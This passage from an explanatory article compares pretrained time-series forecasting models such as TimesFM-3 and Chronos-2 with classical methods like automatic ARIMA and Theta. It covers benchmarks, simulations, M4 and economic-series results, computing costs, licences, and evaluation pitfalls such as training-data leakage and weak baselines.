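The choice of data also matters. Energy, cloud computing and retail supply 66 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench, and many of the energy and cloud series are hourly or more frequent. Long histories with many repeated cycles already favoured machine learning in M4. The ranking of the models hardly changed when Shchur and colleagues gave every domain or every frequency the same total weight, but the size of the lead may still differ between domains and between frequencies.

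Automatic ARIMA has generally fallen between the seasonal naive forecast and the pretrained models. On AutoGluon's *Forecast evaluation leaderboard*, an earlier collection of tasks from 2025, its error was 13% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and automatic Theta's was 14% lower. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, which covers data from monitoring computer systems, automatic ARIMA had 0.824 times the error of the naive forecast, and Toto 1.0 had 0.617 times. Toto's developers built that benchmark and trained the model partly on their own monitoring data, so Salesforce's Moirai is a fairer guide. Its error was 0.710 times the naive forecast's, still 14% lower than ARIMA's.

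### A test on 7,200 artificial series

Public data may have been in a model's training set, so Ebrahim and colleagues generated the series for the experiments that earlier sections draw on. They used nine processes, including autoregressions, seasonal series, a level shift, growth that levels off and intermittent demand. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the main comparison before producing any forecasts.

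This gives 36 combinations of process and length. The table compares each method's average MASE with that of the most accurate method in the same combination. A worst ratio of 2 means the method's average MASE was at most twice the lowest in every combination.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
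| Mean of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was therefore close to the best method almost everywhere, which is useful when nobody checks the forecasts. But it was the most accurate method in only 16 of the 36 combinations, compared with 10 for automatic ARIMA and 4 for the seasonal naive forecast. It was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9.

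ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 most clearly on a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four years of monthly data, where its error was 21% to 24% lower. The seasonal naive forecast also beat TimesFM-3 on this process, at every series length. ARIMA did worst on the series with only two seasonal cycles, where the seasonal naive forecast did much better. Using the seasonal naive forecast for those series and ARIMA for the rest would have lowered the worst ratio from 2.22 to 1.62, which is still higher than 1.31 but closes about two thirds of the gap.

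The gap also depends on which benchmarks are available. In the earlier experiment where the classical methods had to test for seasonality, the worst ratios were 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA was no more accurate on the short seasonal series, but the seasonal naive forecast no longer gave a very low error to compare it with.

The other pretrained models had higher worst ratios than TimesFM-3: 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Some of them were therefore less dependable than automatic ARIMA. Artificial series in the training data may also have helped TimesFM-3, because some may resemble the test processes even if none is identical to a test series.

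### Real monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series, so they could compare the new models with the forecasts that the leading M4 entrants submitted in 2018.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (2nd in M4) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid (1st) | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Median of four methods (6th) | 0.858 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
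| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Mean of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Comb | 0.911 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 |

TimesFM-3's error was 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 5% lower than Comb's, but less than 1% lower than that of the plain average of three standard methods. Four entries from 2018 were more accurate than every pretrained model. Score differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here, because the M4 entries' scores on this sample differed from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03.

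Every series in the sample had at least 120 training observations, which helps methods that estimate parameters. When every method received only the last 24 observations (two years), the pretrained model TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, about 5% lower than the 1.096 for the average of three methods. With 48 observations (four years), this advantage disappeared, with TimesFM-3 at 0.961 and the average at 0.955.

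M4 has been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on some of its series. A cleaner test used 101 American economic series, such as interest rates, from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.540), followed by TiRex and the average of three methods (both 0.556), while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The differences between these methods were not statistically significant. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it forecast that the interest rate cuts of 2024 would continue much further than they did.

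This test is small and uses a single forecast origin, and economic series share the same shocks. They are also highly persistent, which makes it hard for a complex model to outperform standard methods. The test therefore gives no reason to doubt the larger gains on hourly data, but it confirms that standard methods remain competitive on monthly economic data.

### Long horizons and intermittent demand

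TimesFM-3 was no longer dependable at longer horizons. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the horizon to 48 steps, even excluding the process that levels off, its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA.

On that process, all three pretrained models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested wrongly forecast a large fall. After 200 observations, the series had settled near a value of 200, and it stayed there. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. Over the whole horizon, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast, which here repeats the last value. The researchers could not establish the cause, but a program can at least detect such cases by comparing long-range forecasts with the series' recent level.

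On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple summaries of past demand. Its median forecast did no better under MASE than the all-zero forecast. Averaging the model's nine quantiles to estimate the mean removed nearly all of the bias, but the RMSSE was no better than that of the plain mean of past demand. The quantiles of past demand also predicted the distribution slightly better than TimesFM-3's quantiles at every length.

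This agrees with Kolassa's M5 result for historical quantiles. The simulated demand had no promotions or weekly pattern, so real sales with either could give a different result.

### How much data does a classical method need?

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how many observations a classical method needs to match a pretrained model. On 30 datasets, they compared six older pretrained models, including Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, with seasonal naive, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and the tree program XGBoost. They fitted these four classical methods to between 2% and 100% of the training data and recorded the smallest amount at which at least one matched or beat the best pretrained model.

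| Classical methods caught up | Datasets | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| With at most 5% of the training data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| With 20% to 100% | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |
| Never | 16 | |

The six early cases were mostly smooth, persistent series, such as exchange rates and weather, on which simple extrapolation is hard to beat. With the full data, the pretrained models moved ahead again on two of the eight later cases, so they were more accurate on 18 of the 30 datasets.

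Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model if a series has fewer than 700 training observations and at least slight seasonality. Ten datasets met these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, the classical methods were less accurate than the pretrained models on four datasets and had too little data to be fitted on the other six. With the full history, the pretrained models were still best on six of the ten. On monthly M3 data, however, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.602, compared with 2.061 for the best pretrained model, so a company should repeat the comparison as its history grows.

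For other series they recommend a pilot test, because they could not predict the winner from simple features such as length and noise. A random forest classified 40% of the datasets correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing that the pretrained model would stay ahead.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to large collections:

- Where a dataset contained many series, Jerome and Simon averaged up to 200 of them into one. The average is much smoother than a typical single product or page.
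- All the models received the full recent history when forecasting, even when the classical methods had been fitted to only 2% of the data. The test therefore does not show what happens to a product that really has a short history.
- The season length for exponential smoothing and ARIMA was at most 24, so they could not model the daily cycle of 15-minute data, which has 96 steps.
- The classical side had no combination of methods, although combinations had done well in every large contest.

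Fine-tuning, or further training on a company's own data, rarely helped much. With the full training data, the usual lightweight form reduced the error by more than 5% on three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on eleven. On weekly M4 data, the error rose by 52%.

### Computing time and licences

Jerome and Simon measured the break-even point in observations rather than money, but their experiments needed little computing. All the pretrained experiments, including fine-tuning, took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and the classical ones took about an hour on ordinary processors running in parallel.

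Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series with 96 observations each. The last column extends their figures to 100,000 series, with one processor core for each classical method.

| Method | Milliseconds per series | 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.8 | 5 minutes |
| Theta | 9.1 | 15 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 on a GPU | 24.9 | 41 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 on a processor, 12 threads | 47.1 | 79 minutes |
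| Automatic exponential smoothing | 106.7 | 3 hours |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2,370 | 66 hours |

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) describes exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and their combinations as cheap and fast, and warns of the running costs of pretrained models. These timings support his claim about speed for Theta but not for ARIMA. Automatic ARIMA would need more than five hours even on 12 cores, so the average of three methods that nearly matched TimesFM-3 on M4 takes several times as long to compute as TimesFM-3's forecasts. Hyndman's other objections to pretrained models remain, such as dependence on a supplier and the difficulty of explaining a forecast.

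A retailer may have to choose a model by its licence rather than its accuracy. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* specifies a non-commercial licence, so a retailer cannot use the released model in its business without a separate agreement. The licences for TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 allow commercial use, but both models had much higher worst ratios in the simulations.

### What can flatter a new model

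The most discussed problem is that models are tested on data they were trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. One model's training set was often another's test set, and the same data circulated under different names. For example, an Australian electricity dataset was used to train Lag-Llama and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. In documented cases, such overlaps improved test scores by more than 50%.

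Leakage can also occur between different series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast metro journeys in Madrid after training on bus, road and train data, but no metro data. When the training data ended before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When the training data continued through the test period, the error fell 43% to 248, but data from that period would not be available when making a real forecast.

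The Madrid series were all closely related, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where few of the training series were closely related to the target. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 index during the 2020 crash. When the training data for the seven indices ran through 2020, the average error up to 1 May was about 190, which is 12% lower than the 217 when the data ended in December 2019. Single runs improved by up to 37%. After 1 May the two versions were equally accurate. Meyer and colleagues say that the size of the effect in real pretrained models is still largely unknown.

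On fev-bench, developers have to report any overlap between their training data and the benchmark tasks, and Shchur and colleagues replace the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-2's developers reported none. When Shchur and colleagues dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap, they had to exclude one model, but the ranking of the others did not change. Direct leakage is therefore unlikely to explain Chronos-2's 23% lead over the ensemble, provided the reports are accurate. But the rule does not cover related series from the same period or the same data at another frequency, which Meyer and colleagues also count as leakage.

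A weak baseline can have an even larger effect. Hyndman calls this the biggest of the problems that the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir identified. Bergmeir found that many papers used badly tuned statistical methods or left out the usual combinations of them. The choice of software alone can weaken a baseline. On one group of seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues got a MASE of 2.41 from automatic exponential smoothing in a popular Python package and 1.04 from the same method in R, because the Python version ended up with a poor smoothing parameter. A new model with a MASE of 1.5 would look 38% better than the Python version but 44% worse than the R version.

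Developers can also choose favourable tests. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could have looked best if their developers had picked the right four datasets. Most evaluations of pretrained models also use a single test period per series, which has the same drawback as in M5. In the test on economic series, TimesFM-3 was statistically level with the other methods over 18 months, but over the last eight months alone, only the naive methods had a higher average error.

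An average may not show how many series a model improves. Ebrahim and colleagues counted how often TimesFM-3 was the more accurate method on the monthly M4 series, using up to three forecast origins per series.

| Compared with | Average error of TimesFM-3 | Series on which it was better |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 29% lower | 80% |
| Theta | 6% lower | 57% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 4% lower | 54% |
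| Automatic ARIMA | 1% lower | 53% |
| Mean of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 1% higher | 49% |

Even with the 29% reduction, forecasts for one series in five were less accurate than last year's values. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a lower average MASE than the seasonal naive forecast but was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. Its average was lower because the seasonal naive forecast had large errors on the rest.

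Live tests avoid leaked outcomes because entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. TS-Arena, a live leaderboard, includes the seasonal naive forecast and other simple rules as a minimum standard for pretrained models. Hyndman advises companies to run a test on their own data from several forecast origins. If the test period begins after the model's release, those outcomes cannot have been in the training data.
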